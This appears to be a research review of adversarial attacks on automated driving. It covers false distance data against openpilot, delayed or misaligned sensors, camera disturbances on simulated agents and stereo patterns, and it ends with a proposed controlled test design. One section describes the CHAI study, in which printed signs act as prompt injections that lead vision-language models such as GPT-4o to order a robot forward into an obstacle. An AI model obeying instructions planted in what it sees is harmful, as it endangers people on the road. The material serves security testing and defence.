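| Safeguards | Distance attack | Distance and steering attack |
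|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 38% |
| Emergency braking with false data | 19% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own data | 100% | 42% |
| Driver, command limits and braking with false data | 51% | 50% |
| Driver, command limits and braking with its own data | 100% | 52% |

When an attack falsified the distance, using an independent sensor raised the share of accidents prevented from a fifth to 100%. This conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' finding that independent emergency braking stopped only about half of the attacks. The studies differed in speed, software version, simulator and how the false distance changed over time, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

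The simulated brakes also acted unusually early. At 50 mph, they came on at 90% of full force when a collision was still 5.9 seconds away. In the Toyota Camry tests of the road patch's effects, the car's own emergency braking never activated. The 100% result therefore shows what a system that brakes early and has reliable data could achieve, not what current cars would do.

openpilot's limits on commands added little protection against a false distance. They cap acceleration at 2 m/s², but a car can hit the vehicle ahead without exceeding that.

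Faster reactions also helped little against a false distance. A simulated driver who reacted in one second prevented 53% of the accidents it caused, compared with 42% for one who took 3.5 seconds. For false steering, the figures were 78% and 40%. The gain against a false distance was probably small because the driver started reacting only after a cue, such as a collision warning or a gap shorter than one car length. A false distance can delay the warning, and by the time the gap is that short, even a quick driver may have too little time.

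When the attack falsified both distance and steering, the driver alone did better than any combination of safeguards. The prevention rate fell from 69% to 38% when the researchers added only the command limits, and rose again when they also added emergency braking. This suggests that the limits caused the drop, although the researchers attribute it to emergency braking, which had priority over the driver. They did not test a driver with emergency braking but without the limits, which would show whether the braking had interfered.

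The researchers also tried a neural network that took over when openpilot's commands differed too much from the network's predictions. It prevented almost all collisions with the vehicle ahead, but it often steered the car out of its lane, so it prevented only 32.5% of accidents overall. The network also had the advantage of receiving unaltered sensor data.

Driving more cautiously when perception becomes unreliable can prevent some collisions. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a conservative fallback policy reduced the collision rate in highway following from 27.3% to 9.4% when the software failed to detect vehicles, but didn't eliminate collisions. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes a system that responds to false speed readings by cutting the throttle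 and braking as hard as possible. This kept the simulated car well clear of the vehicle ahead, but on a busy road a false alarm could cause the car to be hit from behind.

### Making the software respond late

An attacker can also make a correct detection useless by delaying it. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Pix2seq, a detector that writes its list of objects one item at a time until it produces an end marker. The attack uses a pattern that makes the end marker less likely, so the detector keeps writing. This raised the average processing time from about 0.1 seconds to 3.2 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 53 metres.

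In a simulator, the attacked car hit the vehicle ahead in all 40 runs, while there were no collisions without the attack. It also ran a red light because it was responding to an outdated view of the signal. The car's software predicted how the scene would develop to compensate for the delay, but such predictions usually reach only about two seconds ahead. The pattern also caused some detection errors, so delay may not explain every collision.

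This attack exploits processing time, but its timing is simple. Chen and colleagues kept the delay at its maximum once the attack had started, and left choosing a sequence of delays to future work. They assumed white-box access to the detector, but the attacker could place the pattern on a billboard, beside the road or on the camera, which is much easier than replacing live images. The weakness depends on a detector whose stopping point is not fixed in advance, and the study did not test any production car's software.

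### Combining camera images with old laser data

Cars that combine a camera with a lidar have to match each image with a laser scan from the same moment, which they do by comparing timestamps. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) manipulated this matching so that the software paired a current image with an old scan. Both were genuine, so checking their contents alone might not reveal the attack.

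Delaying the lidar by one frame, about a tenth of a second, reduced one detector's accuracy score for cars from 84.1 to 9.7 and another's from 88.8 to 30.5. The score penalises misplaced boxes as well as missed cars, and an old scan shows a moving car where it used to be, so these falls don't mean that the software missed most of the cars. Delaying the camera had little effect on detection, but a three-frame delay reduced a tracker's accuracy by 73%.

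When both sensors were five frames late, the tracker's accuracy fell by only 1.4%, because the images and scans still matched and arrived in order. Random delays of up to five frames reduced accuracy by 60.5%. They disrupted both the frame order and the match between the sensors, so the test can't show which did more harm. A constant delay could still be dangerous, because the car would be reacting to a scene half a second old.

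The attacker needs access to the car's internal network, as in Zhou and colleagues' attack, but doesn't have to compute an adversarial pattern. Shahriar and colleagues demonstrated the misalignment on a network of four small computers that replayed recorded sensor data. In a separate simulation, they fed old laser scans to the Autoware driving software. In one run, the simulated car failed to detect an oncoming truck at a junction and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They did not test the attack on a physical vehicle, where irregular network delays could make the timing harder to control.

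## End-to-end driving models and small test vehicles

The cruise-control attacks worked by falsifying one number, the distance to the vehicle ahead, which one part of the software passes to the next. An end-to-end model computes a driving plan directly from sensor data and may never produce such a number. The plan is usually a list of waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. The model's intermediate values are long lists of numbers with no assigned meaning such as "lane line" or "stop sign".

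An attacker's search against an end-to-end model has to target the driving plan itself. The car may also have less protection than one running modular software, because it may have no separate tracker to filter out brief errors. Attack success rates measured on modular software could therefore be too high or too low for an end-to-end car.

Many of these systems run some conventional software after the network. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, list nine open-source agents, or complete driving programs, from a public competition in the CARLA simulator. Six predict waypoints, which a controller converts into steering and throttle commands. Some also have hand-written rules that can overrule the network.

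### Disturbing the cameras of two simulated agents

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents from that competition, Transfuser and Interfuser. Both combine cameras with lidar, but the researchers disturbed only the cameras. In closed-loop tests, each agent drove a 1,130-metre city route in dense traffic, processing 20 sets of images per second.

The researchers used three disturbances. The first was blur, which an attacker can cause with sound waves that confuse a camera's image stabiliser. The second added faint "ghost objects", pixel changes meant to flood an object detector with false detections. The third imitated electromagnetic interference, which puts coloured strips across the picture. Designing them required no more than strictly black-box access, but the researchers applied them by editing the simulated images. A real attacker would need equipment that could reach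 the cameras with sound or radio waves, or, for the ghost objects, a way into the camera feed.

The competition's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence:

driving score = R × P

The score is R × P, where R is the percentage of the route completed. P starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5 for each pedestrian hit, 0.6 for each vehicle, 0.65 for each fixed object, 0.7 for each red light run and 0.8 for each stop sign ignored. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

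Without disturbance, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser scored 74.2. Interfuser committed no offences but lost points because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues then disturbed every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, with the same strength per frame.

| Agent and disturbance | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
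| Transfuser, weaker ghost objects | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser, stronger ghost objects | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser, low interference | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser, medium interference | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 |
| Transfuser, high interference | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser, blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Interfuser, weaker ghost objects | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Interfuser, stronger ghost objects | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
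| Interfuser, low interference | 70.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Interfuser, medium interference | 100.0 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Interfuser, high interference | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

The paper's headline loss of up to 99% comes from continuous disturbance. With blur in every frame, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before getting stuck. The score can also be near zero without a crash. Under continuous high interference, Transfuser covered only about three metres of the route and incurred no penalty.

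Intermittent disturbance also caused serious failures. When the researchers disturbed one frame in eleven, slightly under two per second, Transfuser had at least one collision in each of the six settings, judging by its scores. Weaker ghost objects led to seven collisions when they appeared in every fourth frame, compared with three when they appeared in every frame.

The table as a whole doesn't show that interruptions make an attack stronger, though that last result might suggest it. Blur did more harm the more often it appeared, for both agents, but the other disturbances follow no clear order. The continuous version produced the lowest score in four of the twelve rows, about what chance would give if the interval made no difference. One of the two intermittent versions scored lowest in seven rows, and one row was a tie.

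Each score also appears to come from a single drive, since the scores are exact products of the penalties. Sahu and colleagues note that a slight change in one command can alter the surrounding traffic for the rest of the drive. Interfuser even scored higher with medium interference in every frame than with none. Each agent apparently had only one undisturbed drive as a baseline, so some of the collisions might have happened without the interference.

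None of these disturbances is a sequential attack, because they came at fixed intervals, regardless of what was happening on the road. An attacker who waited for a pedestrian might do far more harm by disturbing the same number of frames. As the study describes it, each command depends only on the current sensor data, so the study doesn't test whether a disturbance could persist in the memory of a model that processes video.

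The most useful lesson for production cars is that an undisturbed lidar didn't protect agents whose cameras were failing. The scores don't generalize, because they come from two research agents on one simulated route.

The team also built a small network that detects the disturbances by comparing three overlapping camera views and two successive moments. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but the team had trained it on examples of the same three disturbances in the same simulator. Two general methods for detecting unusual images reached only about 40% accuracy, so the perfect result may not extend to attacks absent from the network's training data.

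### When a fooled model did not steer the car

Wong and colleagues put a fixed patch on a street in CARLA and tried to make three other agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, either stop or steer the wrong way. They had white-box access to each agent's image network but assumed no access to the rest of the agent. The attack is non-sequential because they optimised the patch over images from several drives and ignored the order of the images.

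The stopping attack worked on all three agents. The researchers ran each TCP test three times and got the same result each time. A patch of random noise didn't stop the car, nor did a patch designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting.

Steering was much harder to manipulate. On a straight road, the patch made TCP's network aim left towards the opposing lane, but the car stayed in its lane. TCP and NEAT both compare the direction of the network's waypoints with the direction of the next GPS point on the planned route. If the two differ too much, the agent ignores the waypoints and steers towards the GPS point. When the researchers switched this rule off in TCP, the same patch made the car leave its lane.

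With NEAT, the patch failed on a right-hand bend even after the researchers switched off the GPS rule. They suspect that the controller, which smooths the conversion of waypoints into steering, dampened the patch's effect. To check, they replaced the network's aim with a constant false direction. The GPS rule still blocked this error, but with the rule off, the controller let it through and the car left its lane. A controller can evidently absorb a weak or changing error and still let a sustained one through, much as openpilot's steering limit did against the road patch.

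Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. But the rule checks the car's direction, so stopping for no reason doesn't violate it. This may explain why the stopping attacks succeeded.

Sahu and colleagues also credit Interfuser's safety controller for its smaller losses, but continuous blur defeated that controller. The controller relies on a map of nearby objects that the network predicts from the sensors, so an attack on the sensors can also distort the map. A patch on the road, by contrast, can't change a GPS position. Emergency brakes differ in a similar way, depending on whether they share the attacked camera or have their own sensor.

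An independent check should help a production car too, but this one may not transfer. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, enough to put a car in the next lane, and a navigation route seldom specifies the exact line to drive. The stopping result is also limited, because the researchers exempted the patch from CARLA's simulated daylight, which had bleached its colours. A printed patch would be exposed to real sunlight.

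Newer planners are not obviously safer. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on DiffusionDrive, which generates a path by refining random candidates. A single patch design, used on all the recorded drives, raised the share of plans with a dangerously short time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. Because the drives were recordings, the test can't show whether a rule or controller would have prevented a collision.

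### Printed instructions for a robot that reads

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. Such a model can treat the words on a sign as an instruction. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues exploited this in *CHAI* (2025) with printed text that a person could also read.

The method first uses another language model to propose phrases. It adds each phrase to several pictures of the scene, prompts the target model to choose an action, and uses the responses to propose better phrases. A second search then adjusts the sign's appearance by sampling many combinations of phrase and colours, keeping those that work best, and sampling more like them.

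Burbano and colleagues call this attack black-box because it doesn't require the model's parameters, but the attacker still needs the model's answers and the operator's standing instructions to it. Anyone can query a commercial model, but the answers of a carmaker's private model might never be visible outside the car. The attacker would then have to design the sign on another model and rely on it transferring. The researchers designed their signs separately for each model, though they did test them on new pictures.

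In the physical test, another robot was parked in front of a small robot vehicle, so the correct command was to stop. A printed sign sat on the parked robot or beside it, and the model had to give a command.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the parked robot | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% wrongly told the robot to proceed | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one example, GPT-4o's answer contained a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by a claim that the sign showed it was safe to proceed. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o follows such signs more often because it recognises text more reliably.

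The percentages count commands given in response to photographs taken from the robot, so they measure component-level success, not collisions. The attack is non-sequential because each photograph is answered separately. It also didn't always require much searching. In digital tests of a driving task with GPT-4o, signs with plain colours succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 84% after the full search.

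A production car would be vulnerable to this attack only if it let a model that reads text choose its manoeuvres. Even then, the car might have separate emergency braking, which the robot test didn't include. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might be better at distinguishing a traffic sign from a stranger's note. *Physical Adversarial Infrastructure Attacks on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attacks the driving model Dolphins in CARLA with patches, designed using repeated queries, rather than with readable instructions.

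### Five kinds of attack on small robot cars

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* used two inexpensive research robots, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3. In their very simple driving software, a network uses the lower half of the camera image to select a point on the track, and a controller steers towards it. Each attack had ten runs at 1 to 2 m/s, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. All the measurements come from the Yahboom.

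The five classes of attack were a one-step gradient attack on the image, a repeated version of it, interception of data inside the robot, denial of service, and projected lane lines. Only the projection worked from outside the robot. For the others, the researchers assumed the attacker had already broken into the robot and, for the gradient attacks, also knew the network's parameters.

| Attack | Average change in the steering command | Change in frames processed per second |
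|---|---|---|
| Falsifying the network's output | 0.72 | Almost none |
| Repeated gradient attack | 0.42 | 68.5% fewer |
| Projecting false lane lines | 0.27 | About 4% |
| Delaying or dropping frames | Less than 0.1 | About 75% fewer |

The gradient attack slowed the robot because the attack program ran on the robot's own computer. A pattern computed in advance would not slow it. The slowdown probably explains little of the steering error, since dropping even more frames barely changed the steering.

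The projection misled the robot even though the researchers used no knowledge of its network, and in that respect the result supports the earlier phantom tests on a Tesla. The steering figures don't show whether the robot left the track, and a production car has more cameras, far more training data and other checks. The researchers switched the projector on at a set moment to separate normal driving from the attack, so the test doesn't show whether choosing that moment increased the harm.

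*RACF* (2026) measures the effect of duration more directly. On a QCar 2, another small research vehicle, an adversarial patch succeeded in 50% of tests when it was present for half a second, 90% at one second and 100% at three seconds. The number of frames without a detection rose from 7–8 at half a second to 48–58 at three seconds. This fits the evidence from lidar and traffic signs that a hiding attack has to last. But the tests compare durations of one attack, so they don't show that an attack designed around time works better than one that stays in place.

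Small vehicles also change the physics. A robot 30 centimetres long travelling at 2 m/s covers its own length almost seven times per second, as does a 4.5-metre car at 108 km/h. To the camera, the two drives can look alike. But stopping distance grows with the square of speed:

stopping distance = v² / 2a

If both brake at 8 m/s², the robot stops in 25 centimetres, less than its own length, while the car needs about 56 metres, or more than 12 lengths. A late detection that is harmless for the robot could therefore make the car crash. A robot can also spin or hit a wall without hurting anyone, so researchers can test attacks that would be unsafe on a road. *Beyond Crash* (2026) pursues an ambitious sequential goal, leading an end-to-end model along the attacker's route to a chosen destination. In its physical set-up, the victim is a hobby-kit Donkey Car, and a phone on the back of the vehicle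 ahead displays the patches.

### Striped patterns and stereo cameras

The University of Florida's experiment used a full-size vehicle, but it attacked distance measurement and not an end-to-end model. A stereo system has two cameras side by side and finds the same point in both pictures. The nearer the point, the more its position differs between them:

Z = fB / d

Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. Suppose the correct shift is 30 pixels and the object is 10 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match about as well as the correct one. The system may then report 15 or 7.5 metres.

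As the car approaches, the stripes and the correct shift grow in the picture at the same rate. If the software keeps making the same mismatch, its error stays the same percentage of the true distance. A fixed pattern can therefore give a consistent false reading without the attacker having to time anything.

According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the vehicle behind judged part of the vehicle ahead to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regular objects could cause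 the error without an attacker.

This suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know the particular model, only to have a projector or a surface with the pattern on it. But the university's September announcement gives no success rates, speeds or error sizes, and it doesn't make clear whether the test vehicle braked by itself.

In other research, repetition alone wasn't always enough to distort the distance estimate. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a simple repeated patch seven metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that repetition was one of the three features that mattered most, and tested patches that combined all three on a ground robot with cameras at the height of an SUV's. The Florida team may have used a more effective pattern, or its systems may have been more vulnerable.

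The weakness could carry over to production cars that measure distance with stereo cameras, such as Subarus with EyeSight. It wouldn't necessarily affect a car that uses a single camera or checks the distance with radar. With the team's defences, conventional software recognises repeated patterns and rejects the wrong match, and neural networks respond to those patterns differently. Neither defence requires the car to have seen the pattern before.

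### No controlled test on a current production system

No published study appears to have tested an adversarial attack under controlled conditions on a current production end-to-end system, such as the latest version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The closest evidence is the test in which light patches made a car running openpilot leave its lane.

Tesla's system differs from the simulated agents in ways that could make attacks easier or harder. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* reports that Tesla trained version 12 on data from millions of cars and used drivers' interventions as a training signal. Version 13 takes in higher-resolution video at about 36 frames per second, and version 14 adds longer context and sound. More training data might make the network harder to fool with an odd patch. Longer context, like openpilot's newer memory, could either correct an error or prolong it.

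Such a test may soon be easier to run. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that connects simulated attacks to physical vehicles and has built-in compatibility with Tesla. But connecting a car to the platform doesn't reveal what its network detected or why it braked, so an outside team would still have to judge the attack mainly by how the car drove.

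## How a test that answers both questions would be designed

A test of whether timing makes attacks more dangerous and whether black-box access is enough would have to vary both timing and access on the same cars and the same function. Lane keeping suits such a test because steering changes the next camera view, so the order of frames can matter, and because many cars report on their internal network whether they detect the lane. The function is also common. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, cite an estimate that 86.3% of model-year 2023 vehicles in the United States had it.

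### Six versions of one attack

Combining two attack types with three levels of access gives six groups of runs, called arms. Every arm uses a printed marking of the same size in the same place on the road, and only the method of computing the marking differs.

| Access | Non-sequential | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Uses the network's parameters and scores each view separately | Uses the parameters and simulates the whole approach, including the car's response |
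| Grey-box | Uses the car's lane-confidence readings and scores each view separately | Uses the readings and scores whole drives in order |
| Black-box | Uses public surrogates and scores each view separately | Uses the same surrogates and simulates the whole approach |

The non-sequential markings have to cover the whole approach too, unlike the single-frame patch in Sato and colleagues' comparison.

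The design also needs two control arms, one with no marking and one with a meaningless marking of the same size and contrast. Without the meaningless marking, researchers could mistake a car's reaction to any odd patch for the effect of a computed pattern.

A fixed marking covers only one way of exploiting time. To test whether choosing the moment matters, the team would need a screen or projector and two comparisons. The first would compare showing an image for one second at a chosen moment with showing it for one second at a random moment, to measure how much the choice strengthens the attack. The second would compare the chosen second with an image that stays on throughout, to find out whether the attacker needs to choose a moment at all. Zhou and colleagues' cruise-control study made neither comparison cleanly.

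### Giving every arm the same budget

Each marking should be in the camera's view over the same distance and for the same time, because a longer patch appears in more frames and so has more chances to work, whatever method produced it. A limit on pixel changes is a poor guide to what people notice, so the team could match the visibility of the markings across the study's arms by showing them to people who don't know the study's purpose and counting how many notice something odd. The team should also fix the budget for money, work on site, computing time and the number of trial drives past the target car.

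A team that gets more trials can appear to have a better attack method even when it doesn't. Suppose each new marking has a 5% chance of working on the car, whichever method produced it. A team that can try 50 markings has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works, while a team that can try five has a 23% chance. If only the first team has white-box access, the result will seem to show that inside knowledge matters. Reporting success at several trial counts, such as five, 20 and 50, would expose this.

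A sequential search has to simulate whole drives, so each round takes more computing time. Giving both methods the same number of rounds would therefore favour the sequential one. Limiting both to the same total computing time would better reflect the resources an attacker uses.

White-box access also costs money. If the white-box team gets the network's parameters for free, the experiment measures how much they help an attacker who already has them. An attacker with a fixed budget has to spend part of it on extracting the software, which leaves less for everything else. The white-box arm could do better in the first comparison and the black-box arm in the second, so the experimenters should report both.

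Whatever the budget, the team has to test its chosen markings in fresh runs, because the best of 50 markings in the trials probably did well partly by luck.

### Where the inside knowledge comes from

The white-box arms are the main obstacle, because manufacturers keep their networks secret. A willing manufacturer could run the search on its own computers and hand over only the printed markings. An independent team should still write the search program and choose the software version, since the manufacturer would prefer the attack to fail. Without the manufacturer's help, the team has to break into the car's computer, as the Tencent researchers did, or use an open system such as openpilot.

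Grey-box access may be easier to get. Yang and colleagues report that Honda's lane status reaches the car's internal network as a continuous probability. Hyundai sends a confidence level from 0 to 3, and Toyota and Lexus send a display state that shows little more than whether a lane was detected. A continuous number is the most useful of these to a search program, so a team could run the grey-box and black-box arms on such a Honda without the company's help. However, the number may be a processed value rather than the neural network's raw output.

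If the people designing the markings for the black-box arms saw the same recordings, those arms would no longer test black-box access. A separate group should operate the car and tell the designers only what someone without a connection to the car could observe.

The team could then pair the production car with a close replica. On a model that openpilot supports, they could drive the same car with its factory lane keeping and again with openpilot, so the body, tyres and steering motor would not change. Differences in the results would come from the software, its camera and the limits it puts on steering. *MetAdv* shows that such pairings are practical, since its platform supports openpilot and Apollo as well as five commercial vehicles from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed. The platform can test software alone, software on its real hardware, or a whole vehicle.

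The paired test would show whether openpilot is a good stand-in for the factory system. Suppose the team tries 40 black-box markings and each system fails on eight of them. If the two systems' weaknesses were unrelated, both would fail on the same one or two markings by chance. An overlap of six would suggest that they share weaknesses, which would make openpilot's white-box results more informative about the factory system. It would not prove that white-box access helps equally on both, because the factory system would still have no white-box test. The team would also have to leave openpilot out of the surrogates used to design the black-box markings, because otherwise those markings would be white-box attacks on openpilot.

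### Recording four outcomes

An attack can fail at any stage between the camera and a crash, so the team should record four outcomes separately for every run.

| Outcome | What to record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detection | Lane confidence or detection level | The car's report may differ from what it perceives |
| Wrong display | The lane status shown to the driver | Researchers can't decode it on every model |
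| Wrong control action | Steering angle and torque, position in the lane, disengagement | A curve or the driver's hands can also move the car |
| Harm avoided or not | Driver takeover, emergency braking, contact with a soft target | A safety driver expects the attack |

*OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) shows how to collect most of these signals. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who tested traffic signs.) The lane-keeping dataset it describes holds 389.1 hours of driving from 62 production models. A Comma 3X behind the windscreen recorded data from each car's internal network up to 100 times a second, without controlling the car. Its camera and openpilot's vision model provided a separate estimate of where the lane was.

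The signals differ by make, so the team has to check them before choosing cars. *OpenLKA* lists lane-detection signals for Volkswagen, Toyota, Honda and Tesla but not for Ford or Kia. Using part of the dataset, Yang and colleagues could decode the displayed lane status for 16 of 41 models and kept 13 after further checks.

Their results also show why a test can't use display errors to measure detection errors. They looked for periods of at least two seconds in which openpilot's model had low confidence in the lane line. In half of these, the car's own status never changed to "not detected" (54% for Hyundai, 50% for Toyota and 10% for Honda). A researcher who watched only the dashboard could therefore miss many perception failures, and more on some makes than on others.

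Unlike ordinary driving, an attack may make openpilot's estimate of the car's position in the lane wrong, because openpilot's camera also picks up the marking. The team would therefore need precise satellite positioning and a survey of the track to measure that position. Yang and colleagues recommend a similar check on their own results, since the lane readings become noisier when confidence is low. Researchers on a track would know where the real lines are, whereas Yang and colleagues, who studied public roads, had to infer how often the markings were hard to see from imperfect signals such as the car's status, openpilot's confidence and the driver's steering.

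*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides thresholds that the test could use for the control action. A deviation of more than 0.25 metres from the lane centre is an anomaly, and a deviation of more than 0.65 metres, or any disengagement, is a critical failure. Some deviations don't start in the camera, but during an attack they would look like the attack had succeeded. For example, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 0.4 metres at a merge although it detected the lane clearly, and ran 1.2 metres wide in a sharp curve because its steering could not build up fast enough.

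A straight road with clear markings would avoid most of these errors. Deviations in such conditions stayed within 0.2 metres, but that is close to the 0.25-metre threshold, so the team should also compare each attacked run with the same car's path in the control runs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* describes tests on small robots in which every run starts with normal driving and is logged automatically. Doing the same here would give each run its own baseline and avoid having to choose afterwards which runs to record.

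### How often lane keeping fails without an attack

Yang and colleagues analysed 39,800 seconds of driving with no attacker. For an average of 216 seconds per hour, the status was "detected" while openpilot's confidence was low. The figure was 271 seconds for Toyota, 209 for Hyundai and 37 for Honda. The recordings come from a subset chosen for significant lane deviations or disengagements, so these rates don't represent everyday driving. The makes were also driven on different roads.

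The driver was already steering in 78% of those seconds, often through a sharp turn. The remaining 22% matter more for an attack test. On straight roads with the driver not in control, the car's sideways position varied by more than 50 centimetres over the next three seconds in 36% of cases, compared with 3% when both the status and openpilot indicated that the lane was visible.

Even a 3% rate could mislead a small study. A team that counted that movement as a success would have about a 70% chance of recording at least one "successful attack" in 39 runs with no attack at all. Researchers can use the dataset to anticipate such false positives, but they need control runs on the same car and track to measure the rate for comparison.

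### How many runs each arm needs

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p in each run. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit on p after n failures:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the runs are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on an attack's true success rate is 63% after three failures in three runs and 9.5% after 30 failures in 30. Each unsuccessful combination in the four-car sign study had three runs, so an attack that works half the time could easily have gone unnoticed. By the same reasoning, three successes out of three show only that the true rate is probably above 37%. Wang and colleagues, who ran that study, say they could not calculate statistical significance for single combinations because the results of each did not vary, but these limits can be calculated even when every run has the same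 result.

Comparing two arms takes more runs. For true success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the usual approximation for the number of runs per arm is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%. Telling a 20% success rate from a 50% one takes about 39 runs per arm, or 234 for six arms on one car and one function. Telling 20% from 30% takes about 294 per arm, or 1,764 in all.

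The team can use all six arms to test whether timing matters. With 117 sequential and 117 non-sequential runs, they could distinguish a rate of 20% from one of about 37%. But this average would hide a case in which timing helps only an attacker with white-box access. To detect a 30-point difference in the benefit of timing between two levels of access, the team would need roughly twice as many runs per arm, because four measured rates contribute error instead of two.

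Showing that black-box access is nearly as good as white-box access is even harder. A small study may find no significant difference even when one exists. If both kinds of attack really work half the time, the team would need about 310 runs of each to show that black-box attacks are less than ten percentage points worse. Testing whether black-box attacks work more often than the meaningless marking could take far fewer runs.

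Track time limits how many runs the team can do. The sign study took over two hours for 42 runs per car, or about three minutes per run. At that pace, six attack arms and two control arms of 39 runs each would take about 15 hours, and laying a road marking takes longer than changing a sign. The light would change over that time, so the team should work in blocks, each with one run of every arm in random order. Changing light would then affect all the arms about equally.

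### Why more runs do not replace more cars

Hundreds of runs on one car can establish how often an attack works on that car, but they reveal almost nothing about how many other models are vulnerable. If one of four randomly chosen models proves vulnerable, the 95% confidence interval for the share of vulnerable models is about 1% to 81%, however many times the team tests each one. If none of the tested models is vulnerable, the formula for zero successes applies to models as well as runs, and the team must test 29 models to bring the upper limit below 10%.

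A standard correction shows how much repeated runs are worth when the aim is to generalise:

effective runs = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of runs, m is the number on each model, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same model. Four models with 39 runs each give 156 runs, but if ρ is 0.5, these carry only about as much information as eight independent runs. In the sign study, results were uniform within each combination, which suggests that the correlation can be high.

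The lane-keeping data also support this. Yang and colleagues tried to predict when a car would report "not detected", using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The vehicle model alone gave 0.73, and adding all the driving conditions raised this only to 0.80. They had 18,744 seconds of Hyundai driving, but because those measurements came from few situations, their 95% interval for how a wet surface changed the odds of a "not detected" report ran from 0.77 times to 104 times.

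Ideally, each run in an arm would also use a newly computed marking, because the experiment compares methods of making markings, and 39 runs past the same marking would test only that marking. Using 13 markings with three runs each would take less work, but if runs past the same marking had a correlation of 0.5, the 39 runs would be worth only about 20 independent ones.

### Keeping people safe and the software fixed

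Wang and colleagues ran their tests at low speed on a rooftop and kept the altered signs out of sight of public roads. Lane keeping usually requires higher speeds, so a full test needs a closed track with run-off space, soft targets in place of other vehicles, and a safety driver.

The safety driver needs a rule fixed in advance, such as taking over when the car crosses a line painted outside the lane. Crossing that line would already count as a wrong control action. If the driver has to step in earlier, the team should report the run as stopped early. Dropping such runs would remove some of the most dangerous ones, and counting them as failed attacks would make the car look safer than it is.

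To learn how ordinary drivers would react, the team could replay the car's recorded behaviour in a simulator for volunteers who agree to unexpected events but don't know what they will be. *MetAdv* has a driving cockpit for such tests that records eye movements, brain activity and takeovers. The measured reactions would replace the reaction times that researchers assumed when they simulated drivers' responses to attacks on openpilot's cruise control.

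A software update during the study could also distort the comparison, because a white-box marking would become a transfer attack on a slightly different model. *Beyond Crash* tested this situation in simulation and found that its patches still worked on two versions of a driving model with different internal layers. However, all the versions used the same type of image network, which a larger update might change. The team should block updates where it can, record the software version for every run, and repeat a few reference runs at the start and end of the study. If an update is unavoidable, the team should restart all the arms, including those already finished.

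Disclosure can trigger such an update, so unless the team finds an immediate danger, it could finish its runs before informing the manufacturers, and publish after that. Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars, including those whose cars had resisted the attacks. They agreed with the companies to keep the models anonymous, which protected owners and manufacturers but made the results hard for others to check. Researchers in a later study could agree to name the models once the manufacturers have had time to respond, while keeping the working patterns private.

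### What UN vehicle rules require

Countries that apply the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) approve a new type of vehicle only if it meets cybersecurity requirements. Before approval, the manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, must also test a vehicle of that type, by sampling and with a focus on the risks that the assessment rated as high.

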